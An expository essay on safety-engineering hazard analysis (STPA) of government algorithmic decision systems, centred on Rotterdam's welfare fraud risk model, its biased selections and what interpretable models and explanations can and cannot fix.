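# Hazard analysis of algorithmic decision systems in public administration, and the hazards that interpretable models leave in place

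## Hazards, hazard analysis and interpretable models

Government agencies use algorithmic decision systems, which combine data, software, staff and rules, to handle large numbers of individual cases. The systems help them decide who qualifies for a benefit and how much to pay, select people for investigation, and calculate and collect debts. Some systems apply rules that programmers copied from legislation, such as paying a set amount to people below a certain income. Others contain a machine-learning model, which learns its rules from past cases. Many agencies also use a risk profile, a model or set of criteria that ranks people by how likely the agency thinks they are to be breaking the rules. A risk profile may be produced by machine learning or may simply be three criteria that an official wrote down. Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024), in *Integral system safety for machine learning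 in the public sector*, mention contact with citizens, fraud detection and profiling among the uses of machine learning in government, and say that it is adopted to make services cheaper and more effective.

Some agencies using algorithmic decision systems have stopped payments to people entitled to them or claimed debts that nobody owed. A common response is to call for models that people can understand. How much such models would help depends on where the harm came from. Hazard analysis, a method from safety engineering, is a way to find out. In that field, a loss is an outcome that the people concerned find unacceptable, such as a benefit wrongly stopped. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when conditions are bad enough. Hazard analysis is a systematic search for hazards and their causes, before or after anyone has been harmed. The search extends beyond the model's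 calculation to the legislation, data and labels on past cases that come before it, and to the investigations, payments and complaints that come after it.

### Reliable and unsafe

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave the approach its present form. She begins *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) by arguing that a system can be unsafe even when none of its parts fail, and that engineers widely believe otherwise. Engineers define reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, whereas safety is the absence of unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. Operators who ignore a prescribed procedure are unreliable by definition, but some have prevented accidents by doing so.

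Leveson's standard example is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999. When the spacecraft unfolded its landing legs during the descent, sensors in the legs gave off spurious signals, as was normal. The software registered these signals as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut down the descent engines. The spacecraft was then at a height of 40 metres, according to Leveson and Thomas (2018) in *STPA Handbook*. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. The legs and the software both worked, but the designers had overlooked how the two would behave together, so better legs or more carefully tested code would not have prevented the accident.

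Such accidents also happen in government offices. Two officials whom Delfos and colleagues interviewed in the Netherlands described a citizen who kept receiving wrong decisions. The organisations involved discovered only when they all met that the office receiving certain data interpreted them differently from the office that issued them, and no database needed repair.

Leveson concludes that safety is an emergent property, which arises from the way the parts interact and cannot be established by examining one part. In a later paper on healthcare, *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) illustrates this with a gun that is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, but not equally safe to fire. Calling a public algorithm's model "safe" is therefore incomplete without saying how the model is used. The same risk score may do little damage if a high value leads to a friendly phone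 call, but a great deal if it stops the money for next month's rent. Dobbe (2025) makes the same argument in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, criticising current work on general-purpose AI for confusing safety with the reliability of a model.

### Safety as a problem of control

If safety comes from interaction, somebody or something has to keep the interactions within bounds, so Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. In the basic control loop, a controller acts on a process, observes the effect and acts again. A thermostat does this with a heater and a room, and a caseworker, the official who handles individual citizens' files, does it with payments and households.

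Control theory sets four conditions for the loop to work. The controller needs a goal, which for safety includes the limits that the process must not cross. It needs the power to act on the process. It needs a model of the process's current state and of how an action would change that state. And it must be able to observe the process to keep the model up to date. Many accidents happen because the controller's model no longer matches the process. The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, wrongly believed that the doors to the car deck were shut when he left the mooring.

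"Model" has two meanings here. A process model is the controller's picture of the world, which for a caseworker consists of beliefs, such as that a woman has a job or that a man has not answered a letter. A predictive model produces a risk score. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, connects the two by extending the model condition to require that a human controller have a picture of how the AI behaves as well as of the process. Interpretability directly helps with the picture of the AI. It does not give a caseworker the authority to restore a payment or any new information about the household, so the other three conditions, and the part of the model condition that concerns the process, must be met by other means.

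Leveson used these ideas to explain why accidents happen in a model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). According to STAMP, a loss occurs because the people and devices in charge did not enforce the constraints that would have kept the system out of a hazardous state. STAMP defines control broadly, to include mechanical interlocks, work procedures, statutes, courts and the habits of an office. Controllers form a hierarchy from the legislature down to the machine, and each level imposes constraints on the one below and depends on reports from it. Each level also needs its own process model, which can be wrong. A minister can misunderstand what caseworkers do, just as a caseworker can misunderstand a family.

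Dobbe's 2022 chapter applied this work to AI, with public services prominent among its examples. It defines AI systems to include logic-based models as well as machine learning, so coded rules fall under the same analysis as a neural network. Dobbe takes seven lessons from Leveson's book and works out what each would mean for AI. One concerns requirements, since Leveson attributes nearly all the serious software accidents of the preceding two decades to flaws in what people had asked the software to do, and hardly any to coding errors. Another is that operators' errors are a product of their working environment, which makes "the caseworker should have checked" a poor conclusion for an inquiry. Leveson also holds that systems drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to save money, and that blame makes it harder to find out what happened.

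Predictive policing shows why Dobbe wants hazard analysis to cover more than the model. Developers can adjust a crime-prediction model until its outputs satisfy some statistical measure of fairness, but officers who already concentrate on certain neighbourhoods will still make more arrests there. Those arrests then become data for the next version, creating a feedback loop that an analyst who looks only at the model will miss.

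Dobbe also applies the four conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the subject of a later section, and finds that none was adequately met. This diagnosis is plausible but coarse. An agency that has failed on all four still needs to know which actions went wrong, who took them, and in what circumstances. Leveson and her MIT colleague John Thomas offer a procedure for finding this out.

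### The four steps of STPA

The procedure is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Its developers intended it to be used before an accident, ideally during design. A related method, CAST, starts from a past accident. Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps, illustrated here with a small invented case.

A municipality pays a monthly income benefit. Each month its software checks recipients against wage records from the tax office and flags anyone whose recorded wages exceed a limit and who has not reported them. A caseworker looks at the flag and may suspend the benefit until the recipient explains.

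The first step is to define the purpose of the analysis. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, in this case two: a household with a right to support cannot pay for rent and food, and public money goes to people with no right to it. They then name the hazards. A hazard is a state of the whole system that the organisation can do something about and would never want to be in. "An entitled household receives no payment" and "a household without entitlement receives payment" are both hazards, while "the wage file contains errors" is only a possible cause. Whether a missed payment ends in eviction depends on savings, relatives and the landlord's patience, none of which the municipality controls. The definition of a hazard includes a clause about bad conditions for this reason, and analysts assume that the landlord is impatient. Finally, they turn each hazard into a constraint. For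 the first hazard, an entitled household must receive its payment, and if the payment stops, the municipality must notice and restore it before the household gets into trouble.

The handbook leaves the choice of losses to the stakeholders, who may include management, regulators and customers. A fraud department working alone could easily list only wasted money, and every later step would then overlook wrongly stopped benefits. Dobbe makes a related point about power. Methods of this kind entrench somebody's view of the system, so the people who need protection should take part in the analysis. Choosing losses is rarely difficult in aviation, because everybody agrees that an aircraft should not crash. By contrast, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) observe in *From Silos to Systems* that people disagree about what counts as harm from AI and about how much of it is acceptable.

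In the second step, the analysts draw the **control structure**, a map of who or what steers the process, by which actions and with what feedback. Authority runs from top to bottom, in the example from the national legislature to the municipality's management, the caseworker and finally the payment process. Downward arrows show actions such as instructions, targets and suspensions, and upward arrows show feedback such as wage records, letters from recipients, formal objections and monthly reports.

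An arrow on the map shows only that a channel exists; people may still ignore the instruction or letter sent through it. Drawing the map can itself expose faults, such as feedback that reaches someone who cannot act on it. In many offices, the helpdesk will be the first to hear that a family has no money but will have no power to lift a suspension. Officially, the software's flag is information for the caseworker, who decides whether to suspend the benefit. If caseworkers suspend it after every flag, the software has become the controller in practice.

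The third step is to identify **unsafe control actions**, which create a hazard because they are missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration. The analysts check every action on the map for these four faults. The result for "suspend a benefit" might look like this.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The caseworker does not suspend payment when a recipient has started a well-paid job. | A household without entitlement receives payment |
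| Wrong in the circumstances | The caseworker suspends payment when the recipient has earned nothing. | An entitled household receives no payment |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The caseworker suspends an entitled recipient's payment before the two weeks for a reply have passed. | An entitled household receives no payment |
| Too long or too short | The caseworker keeps the suspension in place after the recipient has proved entitlement. | An entitled household receives no payment |

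Each entry names the controller, the type of error, the action, the circumstances and the resulting hazard. The circumstances matter most, because suspending a benefit is hazardous in some cases and right in others. They must describe the facts rather than the controller's beliefs. "The caseworker suspends payment when she wrongly believes that the recipient has a job" mixes the action with its cause, which belongs to the next step.

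Overpayment shows why the table needs both hazards. A suspension that comes six months late leaves the recipient with six months of debt, so the household may suffer from a missing suspension as well as a mistaken one. The last row depends on treating suspension as continuing over time. If the software has separate commands for "suspend" and "resume", the same problem appears as a "resume" that comes too late. Leveson and Thomas state that the four types are provably complete, but an analyst can still overlook an entry within one of them.

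An entry also stays when a safeguard already exists, because STPA is a worst-case method. Recipients in the invented municipality can object to a suspension to have mistakes corrected, but in the worst case the procedure takes four months, or the letter that explains it goes to an old address.

The fourth step is to identify **loss scenarios**, which are causal accounts of how an unsafe control action arises and leads to a loss. The handbook gives four reasons why a controller might take such an action: a physical controller may break down, the decision procedure may be faulty, another controller may have sent an unsafe instruction, or the process model may be wrong. The process model may be wrong because information was incorrect, arrived late, was never provided for in the design, or was correct but ignored. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking,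 can lead people to ignore correct information. For example, a caseworker may rely on the flag even though the recipient's payslips are in the file.

Four scenarios for the invented municipality will be useful further on.

- The rule in the software adds up three months of wages and compares the total with the limit for one month. People with small, permitted earnings receive a flag, and caseworkers suspend their benefits.
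- The rule is sound, but an employer has mistyped a digit in an identification number, and the wages of a stranger appear under the recipient's name.
- The recipient sends in her payslips on time. They wait for three weeks in the scanning department, while the caseworker's screen shows "no reply" and the suspension continues.
- The caseworker lifts the suspension promptly, but the payment run for that month has already closed.

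In the last scenario, the caseworker took the right action but the organisation did not carry it out. The scenario therefore contains no unsafe control action, and STPA has a separate class for such cases. Finding such scenarios takes imagination, and beginners get stuck at this point. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for writing them, partly to help reviewers spot gaps.

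### Looking for failures instead

Older methods start from the parts of a system. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s, analysts ask how each component could fail and trace the consequences. This works well for pumps and relays. It assumes that components behave the same alone as they do together and, where analysts attach probabilities, that failures are random. Neither assumption fits software or people well. In the municipality, an FMEA would probably identify a crashed server or a corrupted wage file. It could miss the payslips in the scanning queue, because the scanner, the screen and the caseworker all do what their instructions require.

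According to Leveson and Thomas, STPA has found everything the older methods found in every comparison so far, and more, at lower cost. The claim calls for some caution because they developed the method and their evidence includes presentations at MIT's workshops on it. Agencies that have tried STPA have also run into its limits, which are discussed in a later section. The more modest argument for using it here is that it requires analysts to examine letters, deadlines and payment runs as well as the model.

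Researchers have also recently begun to use STPA on the most advanced AI systems, for example in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). An earlier paper, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), applies the lesson of the Mars lander to trained models: each AI may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still contribute to a hazard.

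### Readable, disclosed, explained

An interpretable model is one whose own logic a person can read and follow. For example, a scorecard might assign two points for unreported wages and one for a recent change of address, and trigger an investigation at three points. Anyone can redo the sum. But interpretability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. A benefits rule engine may contain thousands of lines that are each clear but that no one can follow as a whole.

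A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output, produced afterwards by a separate technique. Some techniques change the inputs slightly, record how the score moves, and list the inputs that moved it most. Others fit a small, readable model to the large model's behaviour on cases similar to the one being explained. A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have altered the result, for example that the person would not have been flagged if their wages had been €40 lower. A scorecard's calculation is its own explanation, whereas a post-hoc explanation is a separate calculation that can be incomplete or wrong. Even an accurate explanation may be of little use to the person who receives it. Dobbe cites work by Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan showing that the change a counterfactual describes is not necessarily one a person could make.

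Readable models still need hazard analysis. Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI systems, one of them a linear regression model that warns doctors of late-onset sepsis in premature infants. The same four steps worked for the regression model and for an opaque image generator, though analysts had to adapt them, to different degrees, for a model's opacity, its autonomy and the complexity of its output. A readable model therefore saves analysts some work on the model itself, which is one component of the system they analyse.

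Debates about transparency often run interpretability together with two other things, disclosure and explanation to the person affected. Each can exist without the others.

Disclosure means that the agency has shown the model, or a description of it, to people outside the agency. An agency can keep even a three-line rule secret. Fraud investigators have a motive for doing so, and some of the officials who spoke to Delfos and colleagues defended the practice because people who know which variables the agency uses can change their behaviour to avoid detection. An agency can also publish a model that nobody can read, for instance by releasing the millions of numbers inside a neural network. Partial disclosure is possible through an algorithm register, a public list in which an agency describes the algorithms it uses. A citizen may learn from a register entry that a risk profile exists and what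 it is for, but not what its criteria are.

System Risk Indication (SyRI) was a legal instrument that the Dutch government used to build risk profiles for detecting benefit, allowance and tax fraud. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Dobbe quotes one of the court's findings, that the legislation gave no information about which objective facts could justify the conclusion that somebody posed an increased risk. An interpretable model such as a scorecard would have had the same defect if it had been kept secret.

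Explaining a decision to the person affected is a third matter. A recipient in the invented municipality needs to know that the tax office has a wage record from a certain employer for March, that the municipality believes the record is hers, and how she can show otherwise before the rent is due. She can use that information without ever seeing the rule. A caseworker could write such a letter even if an opaque model had picked out the file, provided that the investigation had since produced facts of its own. Conversely, the municipality can publish a rule that everybody can read and still send a letter that says only that payment has stopped. Even an excellent explanation cannot prevent the loss if it arrives after two months without income.

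### One question for every case

The cases in the following sections range from the opaque machine-learning model that Rotterdam used to select welfare recipients for investigation to systems that do little more than arithmetic. In each case, if everyone involved had fully understood the model's logic, would that have removed the hazard, made it easier to notice, or left it as it was?

"Everyone" here includes developers, managers, caseworkers, recipients and judges. The thought experiment keeps the data, legislation, staffing and deadlines the same. It assumes perfect understanding, which is generous, since real people given an interpretable model will understand less. A hazard that would remain even then will also remain after an agency introduces a better dashboard, a simpler algorithm or a published scorecard, so the agency has to change something else to remove it.

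"Removed" means that the fault lay in the model's logic and that people who saw it would have had both reason and power to correct it before use, since understanding a model does not by itself fix it. "Easier to notice" means that understanding the model would have shown somebody where to look, but the outcome still depended on whether that person had the time, data and authority to act. "Left as it was" means that the cause lay where knowledge of the model would not have helped. All three are judgements about what would have happened, and reasonable people can disagree about them, especially about where to draw the line between the first two. Delfos and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, accept that explainability helps people detect errors but add that mistakes will still occur.

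In the invented municipality, the answers differ for each scenario. Anyone who reads the rule that compares three months of wages with a monthly limit can see the error, and a municipality that had read it carefully would have corrected it before the first suspension. The mistyped identification number is harder to catch. A caseworker who knows that a flag can rest on a single record from one employer has a reason to compare names and dates of birth, and will find the error if the record shows them and the workload allows it. Even if every employee knew the rule, the payslips would stay in the scanning department just as long, and the corrected payment would still have to wait for next month's run.

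## Rotterdam's welfare fraud model: five hazards and what explanations could do about them

Rotterdam pays social assistance, or *bijstand*, to about 30,000 residents who are able to work but have no job and no remaining claim on unemployment insurance. Dutch law requires municipalities to check periodically whether recipients still qualify, and lets each municipality decide whom to call in. Rotterdam used to draw names at random, follow up tips from other residents, or pick a theme, such as all the young men on assistance in one neighbourhood. After a pilot in 2017, it added a machine-learning model that its staff had built with the consultancy Accenture. The model ranked recipients by how likely they seemed to be receiving money unlawfully. Its nominations accounted for 22% of the city's fraud investigations in 2019. The city stopped using the model in 2021.

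Rotterdam later gave journalists the model, its code and, by accident, the training data, so outsiders know this system better than almost any other of its kind. Four researchers at Delft University of Technology, including Dobbe, used this material to analyse the system's hazards with a form of STPA. For each hazard, they asked whether any explanation technique could have removed or reduced it (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*).

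### A score from 500 trees

The model was a gradient boosting machine, which is a long series of small decision trees. Each tree sorts people by yes-or-no questions and corrects some of the error left by the earlier trees. The model adds up the values that the trees assign to a person and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

Rotterdam's version had 500 trees with up to nine questions each, according to *Methodology*, a 2023 account by investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports of how they tested it. Every question is plain and anyone can follow a single tree, but the model is opaque because nobody can keep all 500 in mind.

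The questions used 315 features, the input variables that describe each person. They included age, gender, neighbourhood, about 20 variables on language, and caseworkers' assessments, some of which were about physical appearance. Officials typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 people from the top of the ranking. Some only had to send in bank statements or proof of address. Others received home visits, during which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Some recipients lost part or all of their benefit over small errors, and others received large repayment demands.

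### Weak predictions and uneven scores

The municipality's own report on the pilot, *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2018), describes a test on real recipients. Investigators examined 151 people with high scores and a random sample of 101, without knowing who was in which group. They ended the benefit or reclaimed money in 40.4% of the high-scoring cases and 30.7% of the random ones. In groups this small, that gap could easily arise by chance (p = 0.13). The difference was clearer for ended benefits alone, at 22.5% against 8.9% (p < 0.01). The project team had advised at least 300 investigations, but declared the pilot a success after about 250.

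A later internal evaluation, which Lighthouse Reports obtained, found the model 50% better than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing", which seems too harsh given that result. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), which the city wrote while planning a successor, also reports that from 2018 to 2021 the model's selections led to more ended benefits and repayments than random or themed selection. But about 21% of randomly selected recipients turned out to have broken a rule. A 50% improvement would raise that to about 32%, so about two in three of the people the model selected for investigation would have broken no rule.

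The journalists also examined whom the model picked, using two measures of fairness. Statistical parity holds when two groups have the same chance of a flag, for example when

P(flag | woman) = P(flag | man).

The journalists counted anyone in the highest-scoring tenth as flagged, a threshold taken from the city's code. Controlled statistical parity requires the same equality between people who are alike in every other respect. To test it, the journalists made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to female in one and male in the other, and ran both through the model.

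The two measures can differ widely. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common in the flagged group as in the full data. When the journalists changed only parenthood, the factor for people with one child fell to 1.09, so most of the effect came from circumstances that go with being a parent, such as a past relationship. Language had a large effect of its own. Recording everybody as having poor rather than good Dutch made a flag about 2.2 times as likely. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. These effects accumulated, and a profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as that of a single Dutch man.

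The city had refused to release the outcomes of the investigations in the training data, so the journalists could not tell whether the groups flagged more often also broke the rules more often, or whether the model made more mistakes about them. Their figures show who bore the burden of investigation, which is a serious finding but a narrower one than discrimination. Rotterdam accepted this finding. It said that it had found similar bias in its own tests and had changed the selection of variables four times before it gave up.

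Rotterdam's code already contained a script that checked whether people of a certain gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. The municipal Court of Audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had pointed to a likely reason in its 2021 report *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"). The auditors found that the city had organised responsibility for the algorithm badly, so transparency and fairness got too little attention. They could not trace which choices officials had made on ethical questions. They also warned that low literacy could act as a proxy, a variable that stands in for another characteristic, and bias the results. Citizens could not find out what part the algorithm had played in their invitation to a re-examination.

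None of these failings depended on how complicated the model was. The city's executive accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations, and in July the city issued a plan to hire an algorithm expert and set up an advisory board (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2021).

### Labels from selective investigations

Training a model of this type requires past cases with a known outcome, or label. Rotterdam labelled a case unlawful if investigators had reclaimed money, ended the benefit or adjusted it. The project team decided against using deliberate fraud as the label because its data did not always show intent. The model therefore learned from honest mistakes as well as fraud.

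Only people the city had investigated had a label, and the city had rarely investigated anyone without a reason. According to Gemeente Rotterdam's 2018 report, nearly all investigations followed a signal, such as a tip from a resident or a record of wages. In the data for the first models, 50 to 60% of cases were unlawful, compared with 10 to 25% in random samples of recipients. In the data for the version Lighthouse Reports examined, the figures were about half and 21%. That data also included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative set would have had about 880. Yet age was by far the most influential feature, and young people received the highest scores.

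Such labels inflate the scores. If the scores were accurate for the training data, and the people in it differed from other recipients only in how often they broke the rules, a score of 0.6 would correspond to odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. The odds of a violation were about 1 to 1 in the training data, but 0.21 to 0.79, or about 0.27, among recipients generally. Multiplying 1.5 by 0.27 gives odds of 0.4, or a probability of about 29%, so an official who took a score of 0.6 to mean "probably breaking the rules" would be wrong about seven times in ten.

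Inflation that affects everyone equally does not change the ranking, which is all Rotterdam used. The problem is worse when labels reflect how people came to the investigators' attention. In a hypothetical example from Lighthouse Reports, tips uncover more violations than themed investigations do, and investigators mostly find women through tips and men through themed investigations. The model would then associate being a woman with breaking the rules, although the whole difference came from the method of selection. The journalists did not know which groups this had affected in Rotterdam. The city's project team had similarly asked whether people with high scores and frequent contact with the municipality were more likely to break the rules or only more likely to be caught.

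### Who controlled what

Buszydlik and colleagues worked only from documents: the Court of Audit's full report, the journalists' data and code, the city's entry in the national algorithm register, national and local legislation, and papers by Algorithm Audit, an organisation that gives ethical advice on algorithms. The city's work and income department declined their request for an interview. Their map of the control structure therefore includes some relationships they assumed alongside those the documents establish, and they accept that it may simplify what happened.

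The controlled process is paying assistance to people who need it and are eligible, at the right time and in the right amount. Three teams carry out the human part of the control. Consultants interview recipients and record much of the information the model uses. Team Testing and Monitoring selects people for re-examination, and Team Reinvestigations re-examines them. After Accenture left, a research department maintained the model but did not direct individual cases. The analysts also describe a complaints team, privacy officers, the department's management and the city's executive, but focus on daily operations.

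The analysts treat the model as a controller because the city carried out so many re-examinations based on its scores, despite their bias. Formally, the model only made suggestions, which officials then filtered. In the pilot, Testing and Monitoring removed 242 names from a list of 700, at least 201 of them for administrative reasons: 85 people no longer received assistance, 85 had a suspended benefit, and the city had recently investigated another 31. These checks were sensible, but none tested whether a score was reasonable.

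The analysts derived five scenarios from the map and worked out what an explanation would have to achieve in each. These hypothetical scenarios describe ways the system could have caused harm. The analysts did not trace them through individual recipients' files.

| Scenario | Fault in control | What an explanation would have to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data | An unsafe action | Improve the inputs for the model as a whole |
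| Misread outputs | A missing action | Show officials how the model works and recipients why it picked them |
| Recipients not told | A missing action | Let recipients know why an investigation began |
| Unreliable complaints | An action at the wrong time | Give a dissatisfied recipient a usable route to a better outcome |
| Repeated investigation of cleared people | An unsafe action | Protect everyone from needless repeats |

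This list is loose by the standards of the STPA handbook. It includes "poor data", which is a cause of bad nominations rather than an unsafe control action. It also omits actions that last too long or stop too soon, such as a suspension that continues after the recipient has proved her entitlement. That example is missing because the analysts concentrated on how the city selected people and left the conduct of the re-examination largely outside their boundary. They acknowledge that other analysts might have drawn the map differently and reached slightly different conclusions. A wider boundary would probably have added hazards that no explanation of the model could affect, so the narrow one does not obviously favour their argument.

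They also assumed that explanations would be faithful to the model and meaningful to the reader. A better technique would therefore not change their negative verdicts, and real explanations may help less than their positive verdicts suggest.

### Poor data and misread outputs

The data could be poor because a feature was uninformative or should never have counted against anyone, or because the records were wrong or biased. Algorithm Audit convened an advisory commission that drew up criteria for features in welfare profiling, including whether a feature is clearly linked to the aim of the profiling, whether it rests on somebody's subjective judgement, and whether it could be a proxy for a protected characteristic. Several of the model's 50 most influential features fail such criteria.

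A post-hoc explanation comes too late to help, because it describes a finished model and the remedy is to change what goes into training. But Rotterdam retrained its model every year, so Buszydlik and colleagues also considered techniques that help developers choose features for the next version. They judged these insufficient. Software can calculate how strongly missed appointments affect the score, but people who know the law and the recipients have to decide whether a welfare office may count them against somebody. Buszydlik and colleagues think explanations would, at best, encourage officials to reflect on the inputs.

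The number of features makes matters worse, because bias can fall on people with a particular combination of characteristics. The journalists' profile of a single mother in financial difficulty combined about five features. Each of the 315 features can form a pair with 314 others. The order within a pair does not matter, so the number of pairs to check is

315 × 314 / 2 = 49,455.

For combinations of five features, the number is about 25 billion. Both figures are minimums, since many features can take more than two values.

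Checking every combination is infeasible, but a targeted check can evidently work. The journalists interviewed more than a dozen recipients who had been through fraud investigations, used what they learned to build a few profiles, and soon found large differences. They knew what to test because of these interviews, and an explanation technique would not have given them that information.

Explanation techniques are much better suited to the hazard of misread outputs. Domain experts in Testing and Monitoring were supposed to catch bad nominations, but the rollout plan in Gemeente Rotterdam's 2018 report gave the department a list with only a serial number, an ID and a score. The plan warned that the scores were hard to interpret and that nobody should use them for further analysis or communication. Officials could exempt a group from re-examination if they had reason to, but they had almost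 no way to notice bias in the model's logic. The department also learned nothing about patterns of fraud from the list.

The analysts considered three kinds of explanation for officials. A global surrogate is a small, readable model that imitates the large one across all cases. It never matches the large model exactly, and if it were close enough to rely on, the city could have used it instead. A partial dependence plot shows how the average score changes as one or two features vary, but there are 49,455 pairs of features to examine. The third kind shows officials selected cases, some typical of the data ("prototypes") and some that the typical cases represent badly ("criticisms"). This does not reveal the model's logic, but it may draw attention to people who need special care, such as members of a vulnerable group. Despite these reservations, the analysts think explanations would help most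 in the scenario where officials misread the model's outputs.

For recipients, researchers usually propose counterfactual explanations. Suppose a person with features *x* is selected for investigation because her score *f*(*x*) is above the cutoff *t*. An algorithm searches for an alternative *x′* that is as close as possible to *x* but has a score below *t*. The explanation is the difference between the two. In a scorecard with three items, this might be a single missed appointment. When Buszydlik and colleagues ran an established algorithm of this kind on Rotterdam's model, some of the results changed up to 70 features. An explanation that lists 70 changes is of no use to a recipient.

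Such an explanation may not describe a possible person. Lighthouse Reports found more than 130 dependencies between the variables; for example, anyone listed as a parent must have at least one child. A search that ignores these dependencies can propose a parent with no children. Limiting the search to plausible people solves that problem, but a truthful counterfactual could still depend on the recipient being ten years older.

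### Recipients who were not told, and complaints

The Court of Audit found that the city did not tell recipients when a nomination by the model had led to an investigation. No explanation technique addresses this scenario, because the fault lies in what the city chose to communicate, and recipients who do not know that a model exists cannot ask how it works. The analysts note that European data protection law requires openness towards the people concerned (see the section on EU law).

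It is less clear whether the investigating officials should know how a person was selected. Buszydlik and colleagues could not establish whether they knew, but argue that they need to know in order to recognise wrongful nominations. According to Gemeente Rotterdam's 2023 assessment, they do not know and investigate everyone in the same way. There is a good reason not to tell them. Officials who know that a model has flagged somebody may search harder and find more, and their findings would then appear to confirm the model. But officials who do not know cannot report a senseless nomination back to the people who maintain the model. A city would still have to choose between these risks if its model were more readable.

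Complaints could have alerted the city to errors, but people are reluctant to complain about the office that pays for their food and rent. Complaints may therefore arrive long after the harm began, so the analysts class this scenario as a fault of timing. A model makes complaining even harder, because recipients without technical knowledge have to argue that a ranking was unfair.

For this hazard, the analysts consider algorithmic recourse, which is advice on what a person can do to get a better result. Recourse goes further than a counterfactual explanation, which describes a different set of facts, because it must also describe a feasible way to reach them. It must leave out age and past relationships, which the person cannot change, and recommend actions the person can take, preferably the one that brings the score below the cutoff with the least effort. The analysts' examples are attending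 appointments and supplying information on time. They think such advice could reduce the hazard by giving recipients some control over their scores and perhaps indirectly encouraging complaints. They also want staff to help people understand the decision and exercise their rights.

This verdict is generous. Rotterdam took a more or less fixed number of people from the top of a list, so if a recipient had lowered her score enough to avoid investigation, someone else would have taken her place. Recourse can help an individual in such a system without reducing the number of people investigated for no good reason. The advice might also stop working at the next annual retraining. In the pilot version, more contact with the municipality, including appointments, was associated with higher scores, so the advice could even have backfired by moving a recipient who conscientiously kept in touch up the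 list.

### Investigating cleared people again

Rotterdam's model could flag a recipient again after an investigation had found nothing wrong, even though that result ought to make the city more confident about the person. If a person's features stay much the same from one year to the next, so does the score, and the person returns to the top of the list. According to press reports that Buszydlik and colleagues cite, the city investigated some recipients several times while the model was in use.

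The pilot had already shown how strong this tendency was. Everyone in the high-scoring group had appeared in the city's fraud records before, even if only because of a report that led nowhere, compared with 30.6% of the random group. The project team also recorded an earlier "negative" investigation for 88.1% of the high scorers and 25.7% of the random group. "Negative" presumably means that the investigation found nothing unlawful, since the team used "positive" for those that did. The number of earlier investigations was one of the model's most influential features.

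The analysts conclude that explanation techniques cannot meaningfully address this scenario, because somebody has to change the model's results or overrule them. They also considered two technical measures. The city could set a stricter threshold for people it had already re-examined. That would make repeat investigations less likely, but it would not protect people whose features produce a high score for no good reason, and a plain administrative rule would be simpler and easier to account for. The city could also add small random changes to the data so that the same people did not always get the highest scores. But random changes have unpredictable effects, and carefully designed ones would amount to the city trying to fool its own model. The analysts suggest instead that officials check how often the city has investigated a person before approving a nomination, or that developers train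 the model on different features each year.

Rotterdam already had an administrative rule of this kind. According to Gemeente Rotterdam's 2018 report, officials were not supposed to select anyone the city had investigated in the past year, but they applied the rule inconsistently.

### Would a shorter model have been safer?

Buszydlik and colleagues conclude that explanations could reasonably mitigate only two of the five hazards. From their verdicts on each hazard, these appear to be misread outputs and unreliable complaints. They add that an inherently interpretable model could not have been expected to eliminate the hazards fully either, because the system used 315 features. With that many, even a simple logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results, would in their view have been inscrutable, especially to recipients.

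This part of the argument is weak. A logistic regression with 315 features has 315 weights, and an official could read them all and notice the one for poor Dutch. The weights of overlapping features can mislead, but they are far easier to read than 500 trees. More importantly, the city did not have to use 315 features. In the pilot version, nine of the 97 features dominated the predictions. Nine features form 36 pairs, which one person could check in a few days. Amsterdam and the Dutch student grants agency have used risk models with far fewer features than Rotterdam's, as the next two sections describe.

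A short model might also have exposed bad inputs. One of the first models built by Rotterdam's developers contained a rule that benefits were more often unlawful if the recipient's place of residence was outside Rotterdam, such as in Breda or Suriname. But the city would never have granted assistance to somebody it knew to be living elsewhere. The developers realised that investigators had probably corrected the address after discovering where the person lived, so the model was "predicting" the outcome from a record of the outcome. They could see the fault because the rule was simple and absurd. They warned that the same fault could be hidden in other fields, and wrote a script to reconstruct what the city had known just before each investigation.

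The pilot model's nine dominant features would have raised many questions for a reader. Most recorded the municipality's own activity, such as the number of appointments in the past year, contacts about documents, and earlier investigations. The first on the list was how much caseworkers had filled in under "personal characteristics". High scorers had fuller entries on average than the random group, and an official might well have wondered what that had to do with fraud.

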